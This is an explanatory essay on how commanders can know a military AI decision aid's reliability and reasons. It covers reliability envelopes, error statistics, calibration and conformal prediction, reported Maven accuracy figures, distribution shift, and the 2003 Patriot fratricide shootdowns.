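# Knowing how reliable a military decision aid is, and understanding why it gave a particular answer

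## What are the three ways of knowing a decision aid?

A military decision aid is software that produces a classification, an assessment, a forecast or a recommended plan for a person who has the authority to accept or reject it. An aid might label a vehicle in drone footage, rank possible targets, summarize a day of intelligence reports or draft a brigade's plan of attack. The person using it may know any of three things: how the aid works in general, how often and under what conditions it goes wrong, or why it gave a particular answer. A commander could have good evidence that an aid is reliable but no explanation of anything it does. Writers on military AI tend to use one word for all three kinds of knowledge. Marijan (2025), in *Through a Glass, Darkly*, found that "transparency" in international debates covers explainability, interpretability, understandability, predictability and reliability.

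### What the aids do now

Armed forces use AI for recruitment, logistics and maintenance, but the aids that matter most here work close to the use of force. The simplest detect and label objects in imagery, such as vehicles. Others nominate targets. *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI*, a paper from the European think tank cep, describes the American Maven Smart System as helping front-line operators identify and strike targets, with approvals running through the chain of command. Israel's forces have used target-generation and decision-support systems in Gaza. Marijan notes that Israel has released little about how these systems work and denies using AI to select targets without human involvement.

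Aids now also summarise intelligence and other information, draft plans, predict what an enemy will do and recommend actions. Pfaff (2026), who directs a research department at the US Army War College, discusses such systems, some of them large language models, in *From Reliability to Fit*. The paper's main example is the Army's Next Generation Command and Control programme, which joins previously separate data systems and uses AI to give commanders and their staffs a continuously updated picture of the battlefield.

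Somebody can in principle check some of these outputs, such as whether a vehicle is a missile launcher. Pfaff points out that a forecast of enemy intent or a plan of attack is harder to mark right or wrong, because a plan that failed may still have been the best one available, and a plan that worked may have rested on a spurious correlation. The meaning of "error rate" is therefore much less clear for a planning tool than for a vehicle recogniser.

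The figures may not exist even for the recogniser. Kuntz (2025), in *How the Department of Defense Can Lead Responsibly*, wrote that the US Defense Department lacks tools to predict how accurate and robust its algorithms will be, and does not appear to be developing them. *AI for Military Decision Making*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), recommends training operators thoroughly in an aid's capabilities and limitations, formally examining those involved in lethal operations, and regularly certifying the units that use such aids. If Kuntz is right, instructors would have little to teach about an aid's limitations.

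### One vehicle, one call

Take a commander who has a drone over a wooded valley. The aid draws a box round a vehicle at the edge of the trees and labels it a missile launcher, with a stated confidence of 91%. The vehicle may drive off within minutes. If the label is right, leaving the vehicle alone endangers everyone within its range. If the label is wrong, a strike may kill the crew of a crane lorry. (The case and its figures are hypothetical.)

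*Mechanism-level understanding* is knowledge of how the system works in general: its inputs, training, training objective and internal processing. The commander might know that the aid is a neural network that takes single frames from a daylight camera, and that engineers trained it on labelled photographs by adjusting its internal weights until its labels mostly matched theirs. Because the aid works from single frames, the commander can infer that it cannot take account of the road the vehicle came by or who climbed out of it. The commander cannot work out from this knowledge how often the aid mistakes a crane for a launcher.

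The *reliability envelope* is the set of conditions under which tests have shown the system to perform to a stated standard, together with its error rates inside and outside those conditions. Suppose testers found that in daylight over open ground, 95 of every 100 vehicles the aid called launchers were launchers, but at the edge of woodland only 70 were. These results give the commander a reason to hesitate that a diagram of the network would not. The 91% on the screen is a separate figure, which deserves weight only if testers have compared such scores with outcomes. The envelope helps only if the commander can tell whether the present case falls inside it, which is easy enough with trees and daylight but much harder with, say, a new type of decoy.

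*Case-level understanding* means knowing why the system produced this output from these inputs. An analyst masks parts of the picture one at a time and finds that the label depends on a long cylinder lying on the vehicle's bed. With the cylinder hidden, the aid returns "heavy lorry". If a patrol saw workmen loading drainage pipe in the same valley the day before, the commander learns that the label may depend on a load of pipe. A reliability figure for all vehicles at the edge of woodland could not show this. This conclusion assumes that the masking test correctly identifies what the label depends on, which is not a safe assumption for every method of explanation.

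### Each without the others

The engineer who designed the recogniser may know every layer of the network without knowing how well it performs in the valley. Conflict is harsh, changeable and adversarial, so the data a system meets in the field may not match the data used to develop it. For this reason, a catalogue of studies by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR, 2021) concludes that autonomous systems cannot always be expected to perform as well in use as they did in tests. The engineer cannot learn the size of any drop in performance from the design documents.

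Much more conventional software than a neural network shows the same gap. *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (Creel, 2020), a philosophical study of scientific computing, describes how scientists on the Dark Energy Survey used two standard cosmology packages to implement the same model. The packages were popular and their users were experts, but the cosmology community did not know that they contained coding errors until the scientists compared the results.

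Suppose a brigade buys its recogniser from a contractor who will not disclose the design. Over several months, the brigade's analysts check the aid's calls against what ground patrols later find, recording the terrain, the light and the mistakes. This gives them an envelope, perhaps a good one, but no mechanism. Soldiers know much of their equipment in this way. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, observes that training with a weapon teaches people when it will and won't work, without their having to be its designers or repairmen. Wood is discussing fairly simple autonomous weapons with no AI, such as missiles that home on radar emissions, and it is debatable how far the point applies to neural networks. Some forces may also lack the brigade's months of checking. Marijan warns that the commercial tools in use in Ukraine may include systems that nobody has adequately tested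 for defence. A force that takes such a tool into battle has no access to its design and no record of how well it performs.

The analyst who traced the launcher label to the cylinder can explain that one output, but can't tell from a single trace whether cylinders mislead the aid once in twenty cases or once in two thousand. The computer scientist Zachary Lipton calls a model "simulatable" if a person can work through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. Creel makes a related objection to this definition, which is that a few paths through a program may be easy to follow while the rest are far too complex. Creel asks whether a model would count as transparent if the only path anyone could trace were a failure that immediately produced an error message.

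One kind of knowledge can still supply evidence for another. Google researchers once had an image-recognition network generate pictures of what it treated as a dumbbell, and the pictures included forearms. The researchers guessed that the network had perhaps never been shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it. Creel thinks they would have been unlikely to discover this from the network's successful identifications alone. A vehicle recogniser could have a similar flaw if its training photographs nearly always showed launchers beside escort vehicles. Its test scores would stay high as long as the test photographs also included escorts. An engineer who examined how the recogniser worked internally might predict a failure region, meaning a describable set of conditions in which the system errs much more often than usual, before any tester found it. Testers would then know which conditions to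 test, but they would still have to measure the error rate.

### How older distinctions line up

Creel divides knowledge of a program differently. *Functional transparency* is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules that turn an input into an output. *Structural transparency* is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm, which takes more than being able to read the code. *Run transparency* is knowledge of the program as it ran on one occasion, with particular hardware and data. For example, cosmic rays flip bits in the electronics of balloon-borne telescopes and corrupt the data, and someone who studied only the algorithm or the code would struggle to find the fault. Creel holds that a person can have any one of these kinds of knowledge without the other two.

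Functional and structural transparency both fall within mechanism-level understanding. The difference between them is of little use to a commander but very useful to the engineer who must repair the aid.

Run transparency resembles case-level understanding, but the two only partly overlap. A technician may establish that the camera was working, the frame was recent and the software was the approved version, and still not know what in the picture produced the label. Even a complete record of the calculation may not help. Creel notes that a person with the input and weights of a smaller network could trace the response of every neuron without learning why the network classified the image as it did. Explanations of single outputs can also fall under another category in Creel's scheme, functional transparency. LIME, for example, fits a simple model around one prediction and lists the few features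 that weighed most in it, such as sneezing and headache for a diagnosis of flu. Creel counts this as a type of functional transparency because it gives the part of the decision rule used in that instance.

Creel's scheme does not cover the reliability envelope. Creel accepts that a system's record of success matters in judging it, but that record does not show how the system works. The scheme also leaves out secrecy, because Creel's subject is the opacity that troubles skilled people who already have access to the system. A commander using a contractor's closed product faces both secrecy and complexity.

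Human-factors research studies how people work with machines. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviews why people in that setting fail to rely on automation appropriately. For a decision aid, appropriate reliance means accepting the output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Lee and See argue that trust guides reliance when complexity and unanticipated situations make a complete understanding impractical. A commander with only a few minutes is in roughly that position. They say trust can rest on three things: performance (what the automation does and how dependably), process (how it operates and whether its methods suit the task) and purpose (what its designers built it for).

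Performance is close to the envelope, and process is close to mechanism-level understanding. Purpose has no direct counterpart, but it can give an early hint that an aid has left its envelope. For example, a recogniser built to count lorries on supply routes has probably never been tested on launchers under trees. None of these grounds is specifically about a single output, so a commander could be satisfied on all three and still wonder about the aid's answer for a particular vehicle. Trust also differs in kind from an envelope, because trust is an attitude that people can hold on very little evidence, whereas an envelope has to come from tests.

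Arthur Holland Michel's *The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020), a UNIDIR report, uses the terms predictability and understandability. UNIDIR's short version is that AI should do what people expect, and for intelligible reasons. Predictability sounds like the envelope, but an example that Wood quotes from the report complicates the match. A drone mapping a network of tunnels may be technically predictable and exceptionally reliable, yet its operators cannot say in advance exactly what it will do, because they don't know what is in the tunnels. Wood replies that the same is true of soldiers on such a mission, and that the question should be whether people can predict what the system will do given various inputs.

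An envelope answers a less precise version of Wood's question, because it gives the share of right answers over a certain type of picture but does not settle the answer for any one picture. An aid can also be predictable without being accurate. One that labels every crane lorry a launcher is perfectly predictable on crane lorries and always wrong about them, and a commander who knows this can allow for it.

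Understandability covers two kinds of knowledge, since "intelligible reasons" could mean the general rule the aid follows or the reasons for one answer. Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, add that neither predictability nor understandability is static or universally measurable. Both depend on the surroundings and on the people who use the system. This seems true of the launcher case too, where the reliability figure for open ground doesn't hold among trees, and an explanation of the label that satisfies an imagery analyst may mean nothing to an infantry officer.

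### Can the envelope stand in for the case?

Of the three kinds of knowledge, the envelope is the most plausible one for an armed force to give every commander. Testers can establish it once and put it in a manual, so nobody has to interpret a neural network under time pressure. People disagree about whether knowing the envelope is enough.

William Boothby, a former deputy director of the Royal Air Force's legal services, wrote *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), a post for West Point's Lieber Institute, about AI systems that turn data into answers in ways nobody understands. He asks whether acceptable answers in tests justify using such a system in operations. It may have reached the right answers for the wrong reasons, and the same logic may later produce a disastrous one. Boothby applies this concern to aids that support human decisions as well as to autonomous weapons. He expects states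 to settle on degrees of trust, with a higher threshold where a mistake would be more serious.

Wood leans the other way, seeing explanations as mainly useful to the people who design and troubleshoot a system. In Wood's view, the person who deploys it needs to predict its behaviour reliably and respond accordingly, and can do so without a full explanation after enough training with that particular system. Pfaff would decide by task, treating reliability as a fine standard for identifying enemy vehicles but a poor one for plans and forecasts.

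The launcher is therefore the strongest case for relying on reliability, but even here the two sides disagree. Someone on Wood's side can say that the commander has what the decision requires if the aid is right often enough about similar vehicles in similar terrain. Someone who shares Boothby's worry will ask how the commander knows that this vehicle is like the ones in the tests, since the aid's reason for the label may be the only sign that it isn't.

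## How is a reliability envelope measured?

A commander can judge whether a vehicle is like the ones in the tests only if the testers recorded the test conditions. A useful envelope therefore gives an error rate, with a margin of uncertainty, for each set of conditions. The arithmetic is fairly easy, but most of the difficulty is in first deciding what counts as a mistake and which cases to include.

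### Defining an error

A launcher recogniser can make two kinds of error. A *false alarm* is identifying something as a launcher when it isn't one, and a *miss* is failing to identify a real launcher. The recogniser scores each object and labels it a launcher if the score passes a threshold. Engineers can reduce misses by lowering the threshold, but this causes more false alarms, such as lorries labelled as launchers. Raising it has the opposite effect.

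"False alarm rate" is ambiguous. It can mean the share of the aid's launcher identifications that are wrong, the share of other vehicles that it wrongly flags as launchers, or the number of wrong identifications per unit of area. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of a book about the US military's Project Maven, uses the last measure. Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to find objects in drone video and grew into a targeting platform. Long after its deployment in Ukraine, it still produced ten incorrect detections per square kilometre assessed. That figure gives some idea of how much work analysts face in checking detections, but the chance that a particular detection is wrong also depends on how many correct detections each square kilometre produced.

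Testers must also decide what counts as a correct detection. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes the 2019 American raid on the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. Maven detected a vehicle that US personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and blew off the arm of a third, who said they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. Even if his account is accurate, a test of whether Maven can find vehicles would score this detection as correct, so the error rate from that test cannot be used as the error rate for identifying enemy vehicles.

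The definition might be looser at sea. In the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Katrina Manson, the Bloomberg journalist whose book the review discusses, relays an argument she has heard about a war in the Pacific. If civilian ships have had time to leave an area, an algorithm that detects something there may be good enough, even if it can't tell which ship it is. By that standard, confusing one enemy ship with another hardly matters, but flagging a friendly vessel as a target would still be a grave error.

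Somebody also has to establish the right answer for every test case, and people make mistakes. Manson told The Wire China that Maven's first labellers, volunteers from the armed services, were inconsistent and sometimes scrawled expletives on the imagery. They were labelling pictures for training, but test pictures need labels too. If labellers get one test picture in twenty wrong, a measured error rate of 5% could come mostly from their mistakes.

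### Choosing conditions and cases

The next step is to list the conditions that might change the aid's performance. Terrain, light, weather and cover are obvious ones, but equipment can matter too. Manson mentions that a drop of ocean spray can interfere with tracking on a vessel with only one camera. A condition is most useful if the commander can recognise it in the field, as with snow on the ground. A commander would need software to warn of a condition such as "unusual image statistics".

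Just four terrains, three kinds of light, three kinds of weather and two levels of cover make 72 combinations, and few armies will test them all. Testers can merge some combinations and concentrate on those a mission is likely to involve. They should record the rest as untested.

Within each condition, the test cases should be a fair sample of what the aid will encounter there. Clear pictures of parked vehicles are easy to collect, but a test built from them will overstate the aid's reliability. The mix of objects matters just as much. Suppose an aid flags 90% of launchers and wrongly flags 2% of other vehicles. In a test with 500 launchers and 500 lorries, it flags 450 launchers and 10 lorries, so 98% of its flags are correct. In a district with 10 launchers and 990 lorries, the same detection and error rates produce 9 correct flags and about 20 wrong ones, so only 31% are correct. To report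 the share of flags that are correct, testers need a realistic proportion of launchers in the test, or they must adjust the result for it.

Field records reveal more about false alarms than about misses. A brigade that sends patrols only where its aid reports launchers will learn which reports were false, but much less about which launchers the aid missed. To measure misses, testers have to know where all the launchers were, which usually means placing them on a range or searching a sample of the ground without relying on the aid.

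### A thousand launcher calls

Suppose testers run a winter trial in which a recogniser makes 1,000 launcher calls. They also know how many launchers were present. (All the figures are invented, and this is not the recogniser from the wooded valley.)

| Condition | Launcher calls | Right | Share right | 95% interval | Launchers present | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear open ground | 800 | 760 | 95% | 93–96% | 950 | 190 (20%) |
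| Snow or partial cover | 200 | 120 | 60% | 53–67% | 300 | 180 (60%) |
| All | 1,000 | 880 | 88% | 86–90% | 1,250 | 370 (30%) |

The overall 88% is an average weighted by the share of calls in each set of conditions (0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 60%). A commander who knew only that figure would trust the aid too little in the open and far too much in snow. Snow and partial cover accounted for a fifth of the calls but 80 of the 120 false alarms. The testers can identify this failure region only because they recorded the weather and cover for every call.

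The rate for a region may average over conditions in which the aid performs very differently. For example, it might get 80 of 100 calls right behind partial cover but only 40 of 100 right in snow. Splitting the data further would reveal this difference, but each rate would then rest on half as many calls. Splitting also creates more chances for error. If testers calculate a 95% interval for each of 72 combinations, they should expect three or four to miss the true rate by chance. A surprisingly bad combination is therefore worth retesting with new calls before anyone writes it into a manual.

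### How much a test can prove

The 60% is an estimate from 200 calls, and another 200 in the same conditions would probably give a slightly different figure. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that, over many repeated tests, captures the true rate about 95% of the time. For a share p measured on n independent calls, a common approximation is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

With p = 0.6 and n = 200, the margin is about 7 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 53% to 67%. Because the margin shrinks with the square root of the number of calls, the testers would need four times as many calls to halve it, or 800 in snow and partial cover alone.

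This approximation fails when the aid has made no errors, because it gives a margin of zero. Testers can instead find the highest error rate at which a perfect score would not be too surprising. If the aid errs with probability e, the chance of n correct calls in a row is (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for e gives an upper limit at 95% confidence, which is about 26% for ten calls. An aid that is wrong a quarter of the time would still pass a ten-call demonstration about once in 18 attempts. To show an error rate below 1%, testers need 299 calls if all are correct, or 473 if one is wrong. At 299 calls for each of the 72 combinations, the trial would take more than 21,000 calls.

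*Point, click, destroy* describes a much smaller test. Just before a drone strike, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it detected the man in less than a second. This is some evidence of Maven's speed but little evidence of its reliability, because one success rules out only a miss rate above 95%, and somebody chose the clip because the analyst had nearly overlooked a person in it.

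These calculations assume that calls are independent, but video frames are not. If the aid mistakes a crane for a launcher in one frame, it will probably do so in the next. Suppose the 200 calls in snow and partial cover came from 20 vehicles, with ten frames of each, and the correlation between frames of the same vehicle was 0.5. They would then carry about as much information as 36 independent calls, and the interval would widen to roughly 44% to 76%. Testers should report the number of vehicles and occasions as well as the number of frames.

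### What the confidence score is worth

Many aids attach a score to each call, such as the 91% on the drone commander's screen. An aid is *calibrated* if its scores match the observed frequencies. Let S be the score and let Y equal 1 when the call is right and 0 when it is wrong. Calibration means that

P(Y = 1 | S = s) = s

for every score s that the aid gives. In words, 80% of the calls scored at 80% are right, and likewise for every other score.

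Suppose the recogniser in the winter trial had shown 88% on every call. Since 88% of its calls were right, the score would have been perfectly calibrated over the trial as a whole, but useless for deciding which calls to doubt. *Discrimination* is the ability to give right calls higher scores than wrong ones. A common measure of it is the chance that a randomly chosen right call has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong call, with ties counting as half. For the constant 88% this is 0.5, the same as would be expected from random scores.

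An aid that showed 95% in the open and 60% in snow or partial cover would also be calibrated, and its discrimination would be about 0.77. If it showed 99% and 90% instead, its discrimination would still be about 0.77, because the calls would be ranked in the same order, but both scores would be too high. Engineers can often correct this by rescaling the scores against test results. Rescaling cannot help the aid with the constant score, because it gives good and bad calls the same score.

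Scores can be calibrated overall but not in a particular condition, as with the constant 88% in snow. In the wooded valley, the aid showed 91% at the edge of woodland, where 70 of every 100 launcher calls were right. These figures don't necessarily conflict, since calls scored at 91% may be right more often than the average woodland call. To check, testers would count how many of the woodland calls scored near 91% were right. They would need plenty of data, because with 40 such calls the margin of error would be around 9 points either way.

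### Letting the aid decline

An aid can use *abstention*, making a call only when its score or the conditions meet a rule and otherwise handing the case to a person. If the winter recogniser made calls only over clear open ground, 95% of its calls would be right instead of 88%, but it would make no call on any of the 300 launchers in snow or partial cover. The screen must therefore show an abstention as "unsure" and not as an empty patch of forest.

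Testers can put an upper limit on the error rate of a rule that decides when the aid answers and when it declines. They fix the rule first, run it on fresh cases and calculate the limit from the errors among the cases the aid answers. With 40 errors in 800 answers, the limit is about 6.5% at 95% confidence. It applies to future answers only if they come from conditions like those of the test. It does not limit how often the aid declines, so an aid can look very reliable by answering only the easiest cases. If testers try dozens of rules on the same data and keep the best one, the limit no longer holds without a correction.

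*Conformal prediction* lets the aid answer with a set of labels, and guarantees how often the set will contain the true one. Suppose testers want the set to contain the true label at least 90% of the time. They take 99 pictures that the aid has not trained on and whose true labels they know. For each picture, they calculate a strangeness score, for example 1 minus the probability that the aid gave to the true label. They use the 90th smallest score as a cut-off. For a new picture, the aid returns every label whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

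With a cut-off of 0.85, the aid returns every label it gives a probability of at least 15%. If it gives the vehicle 62% for launcher, 30% for crane lorry and 8% for tanker, it returns "launcher or crane lorry", which at least suggests what to look for on another pass of the drone.

The guarantee assumes that the new picture comes from the same source as the 99. Its strangeness score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of landing in the first 90 (slightly more if some scores tie). In general, with n pictures and a permitted failure rate α, testers use the score at rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the cutoff, and the true label falls in the set with probability at least 1 − α. The aid's probabilities don't need to be calibrated. A poor aid produces larger sets, and a set that contains every label is useless even though it is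 always correct.

The 90% guarantee is an average over all pictures. If 80% of the pictures show open ground and the rest show snow, the set could contain the true label 97.5% of the time on open ground and only 60% of the time in snow, and the average would still be 90%. Testers can calculate a separate cut-off for snow if they have enough snow pictures and have defined the group in advance. The 90% also doesn't apply to the cases where the set contains only "launcher". Testers need to measure the error rate for those cases separately, because a commander is most likely to act on them. The guarantee doesn't mean there is a 90% chance that the set contains the true label for the particular vehicle on the screen.

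### Putting the limits into words

An envelope requires a standard as well as a measurement. If at least 90% of launcher calls must be right, the winter recogniser meets the standard over open ground, where the whole interval lies above 90%. It fails in snow or partial cover, where even the top of the interval is 67%. Statistics cannot set the standard. Manson says that people expect the US to accept more risk in a fight at sea than in one on land, and certainly more than in a city.

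The entry in the commander's manual might then read: "Over clear open ground in daylight, when the aid reports a launcher, it is right about 19 times in 20, but it misses 1 launcher in 5. In snow or when launchers are partly hidden, its reports are right only about 3 times in 5, possibly as few as half the time, and it misses 3 launchers in 5. Nobody has tested the aid at night or against decoys." The last sentence is needed because an officer could easily take a missing entry to mean there is no known problem.

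### The published figures for Maven

No such entry is public for Maven, although one could help the more than 100,000 personnel who use the system (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The best-known accuracy figures come from Bloomberg's 2024 reporting, which York (2024) summarizes in *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields*. Soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven, and only 30% for Maven in snow. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, another summary of Bloomberg's reporting, adds that the soldiers were analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps and that Maven's training data was weighted towards desert settings.

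York's summary is about tanks and the second is about "objects", so it isn't clear what the 60% measures. It reads most naturally as the share of real objects that Maven recognised, which would mean that Maven failed to recognise about 40% of them and that the false alarm rate is unknown. Neither summary gives the number of images. If the snow figure came from 50 images, its 95% interval would run from about 19% to 44%. The drop from 60% is probably too large to be chance, but the snow figure isn't precise enough for a precise entry in the envelope.

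Two accounts of Maven's first months give very different pictures of its accuracy, but both could be true. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats a report that an algorithm sent to the Middle East in December 2017 identified people, vehicles and buildings with about 80% accuracy a week into combat trials. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, another review of Manson's book, writes that more than half of Maven's detections were incorrect in early use in Somalia. The places were different, and the 80% may be the share of real objects that the algorithm identified, while Kraus's figure is the share of its detections that were wrong. An aid that finds most of the vehicles in a scene can also produce many false alarms.

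Manson's reporting also gives figures by region. *Point, click, destroy* puts the success rate of some models at 70% in Afghanistan and 30% in the Philippines, where people stood out less against green jungle than against dusty ground. In Ukraine, Manson told The Wire China, detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%, and the algorithms couldn't tell a working tank from one with its turret blown off. The scores began to recover after the vendors retrained the algorithms on new images. Together, these figures roughly outline an envelope in which the models do well in desert and poorly in jungle and snow, but they lack the definitions and sample sizes needed to use it.

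The comparison with people is less reliable than the figures of 84% and 60% suggest. According to Manson, the Maven team struggled to say whether algorithms were better or worse than humans, partly because it had no baseline for human performance. Team members also objected, reasonably, that the comparison was unfair, because an algorithm could search far more territory than any person and pass what it found to someone for checking. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* likewise describes analysts reviewing the AI's labels. When analysts check an aid's output, testers need the error rate of the aid and analyst together, which neither figure measures.

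The 2024 figures are out of date, and nothing as specific seems to have replaced them. Kraus notes that Maven has been exempt from journalists' freedom-of-information requests for years. In 2026 Manson said that the military had gathered an enormous amount of imagery of Chinese vessels and that accuracy was still lower than anyone would want, but gave no number. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which runs Maven's imagery work, claims in *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* that the system separates objects from non-objects "with high accuracy". The agency's director, discussing with The Cipher Brief how to judge Maven's year, used speed as the measure and said delays were down 80%.

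A journalist can also look at what happened after strikes. In *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), Shabibi finds no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. Looking at outcomes tests the claim that matters most to civilians, but it can't show the recogniser's error rate. Civilian deaths also depend on how many strikes commanders order and where, and the number of Maven-aided strikes in Iraq and Syria remains classified.

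DefenseScoop (2024) reported the NGA's launch of a pilot programme to accredit computer vision models, which aims to set a government standard for assessing their robustness and reliability. By May 2026, the agency was inviting companies into a 90-day validation process, according to ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* (2026). In Defense Daily's *NGA Launches Accreditation Pilot for AI Models*, the agency's director defines accreditation as an evaluation of how a programme develops and tests its models. A commander would therefore have some reason to believe an accredited developer's test results, but would still need to see them.

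## When does a measured envelope stop holding?

A manual entry such as "right about 19 times in 20 over open ground" describes how the aid performed in a past trial. It is a good guide to later calls only if the new scenes resemble the trial's and the software is the same. The weather or the equipment may have changed, an enemy may have found out where the aid fails, or a contractor may have installed a new version. Some aids, especially language models, also make mistakes with no pattern that a user could learn, which makes the entry hard to write.

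### Conditions nobody tested

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the conditions in which people test a system and those in which they use it. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports a case that Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, disclosed in 2021. An experimental target-recognition program first worked from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. The Air Force then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. On that data, the program was right perhaps 25% of the time, but its confidence fit a success rate of 90%.

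Simpson blamed the training data. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator, explains in the same article that a program becomes brittle when it learns from too many images taken from one vantage point. Developers of driverless cars can collect more pictures, but an air force can't easily photograph Chinese or Russian missiles from every angle.

Simpson gave no number of images, and the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so nobody can tell from his account which change caused the failure. His account is still good evidence that a confidence score may stay high when conditions change. Engineers calibrate scores on the images they have, and nothing in that procedure makes the scores fall when new images differ from those.

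The easiest safeguard is to have software compare the sensor, viewing angle and terrain with the manual's list and mark a call "untested" if they don't match. This works only for conditions that somebody thought to record. For other conditions, people have to check calls against the truth. In a case as bad as Simpson's, five checked calls would probably be enough to reveal the problem. A program that was right 90% of the time would have less than a 1% chance of getting two or fewer of the five right, while one that was right 25% of the time would have about a 90% chance.

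Smaller declines are much harder to spot. Suppose a brigade checks 20 randomly chosen calls over open ground, where the manual lists the aid's accuracy as 95%, and raises an alarm if at least four are wrong. This rule would detect a fall to 70% about nine times in ten. If accuracy were still 95%, fewer than one in 50 such checks would raise a false alarm. But the rule would detect a fall to 90% only about 13% of the time, even though the aid would then be making twice as many mistakes as it would at 95%.

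### The Patriot shootdowns

The best-documented failure of this kind in combat involved Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, which used no neural network. Patriot tracks objects by radar and classifies them by their flight profile and other characteristics. It is a decision aid in semi-automatic mode, where it fires only if an operator authorises it, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot units made 11 engagements. Nine were against ballistic missiles, and the other two destroyed friendly aircraft and killed three aircrew.

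John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot for more than 35 years and helped the Army examine why the shootdowns happened. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates lower down, where the air is more cluttered and classification mistakes are much more likely. The Army initially told units not to use the automatic mode, but its apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 made it attractive.

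There had been several warnings. The Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets* describes how stray signals from jamming pods, airport radars and other equipment gave Patriot false targets in 1991, and units then switched from automatic to manual firing. UPI (2003) reported that a 1993 military test in crowded airspace produced high levels of simulated "fratricide", the military term for killing one's own side. A 1995 paper found that waiting 60 seconds before firing would cut the likelihood of fratricide by 86% without letting any more hostile aircraft through.

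*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that operational tests also showed that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it was tracking. Another weakness was IFF (identification friend or foe), the system an aircraft uses to answer an electronic challenge from the ground. The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, found that the encrypted form of IFF performed very poorly in Iraq and that many training exercises had already revealed the problem.

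Hawley writes that operator training, tactics and standing procedures did not cover the misclassification problem, and that the Army let users go on believing Patriot would not confuse aircraft with missiles. The Army taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. For 12 years it had also focused their training on ballistic missiles, and in a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), it conceded that some of the skills they needed to track other air traffic had atrophied.

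The first shootdown came in the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, as an RAF Tornado descended towards its base in Kuwait. In the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the British board of inquiry found that Patriot had labelled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, and had shown it coming straight at the battery. The classification criteria were very broad because they covered missiles available worldwide, not just those Iraq was known to have, and the Tornado's descent happened to meet these criteria.

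Several other safeguards had failed. The Tornado's IFF had a fault that its crew didn't know about. The Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode, and its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the Patriot crew had a poor picture of the surrounding air traffic. The board says they had about a minute to decide, although Hawley puts it at less than ten seconds. If they had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. They fired in accordance with their rules of engagement. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (DVIDS, 2004) reports that US Central Command's investigation found no negligence.

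Afterwards, commanders had units put their launchers on standby so that Patriot could not fire until somebody had checked again. But on 2 April it shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. According to Central Command's account, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile, and the matching reports made everyone more confident. Agreement between two batteries is strong evidence only if they tend to make different mistakes, which is doubtful when both use the same kind of radar and software.

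The accounts differ on what happened next. According to Central Command's summary, the command centre ordered the launch. Hawley writes that electromagnetic interference had created a false missile track, and that the officer in charge told the batteries to bring their launchers to "ready" only as a preparation. The batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for the nonexistent missile and found the jet. If Hawley is right, the officer either didn't know or had forgotten how the system would respond to a change of launcher status. A table of error rates would not have filled that gap in understanding the mechanism.

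The type of failure was known, and the Army could have warned every crew that Patriot might mistake an aircraft for a missile, especially if IFF failed. But nobody seems to have measured well how often a crew and its Patriot would make this mistake together. The developers assumed that operators would compensate for the misclassifications, and Hawley says nobody verified this in testing. The newest interceptor had also been through only four operational tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*.

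A test made up mostly of missiles would not have helped much either. The Defense Science Board notes that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the 30 days of the campaign, while Patriot had nine engagements with ballistic missiles. Its two shootdowns of coalition aircraft were 18% of all its engagements, even though a rate of roughly one per 20,000 sorties sounds very reliable. The arithmetic is the same as with the launchers and lorries.

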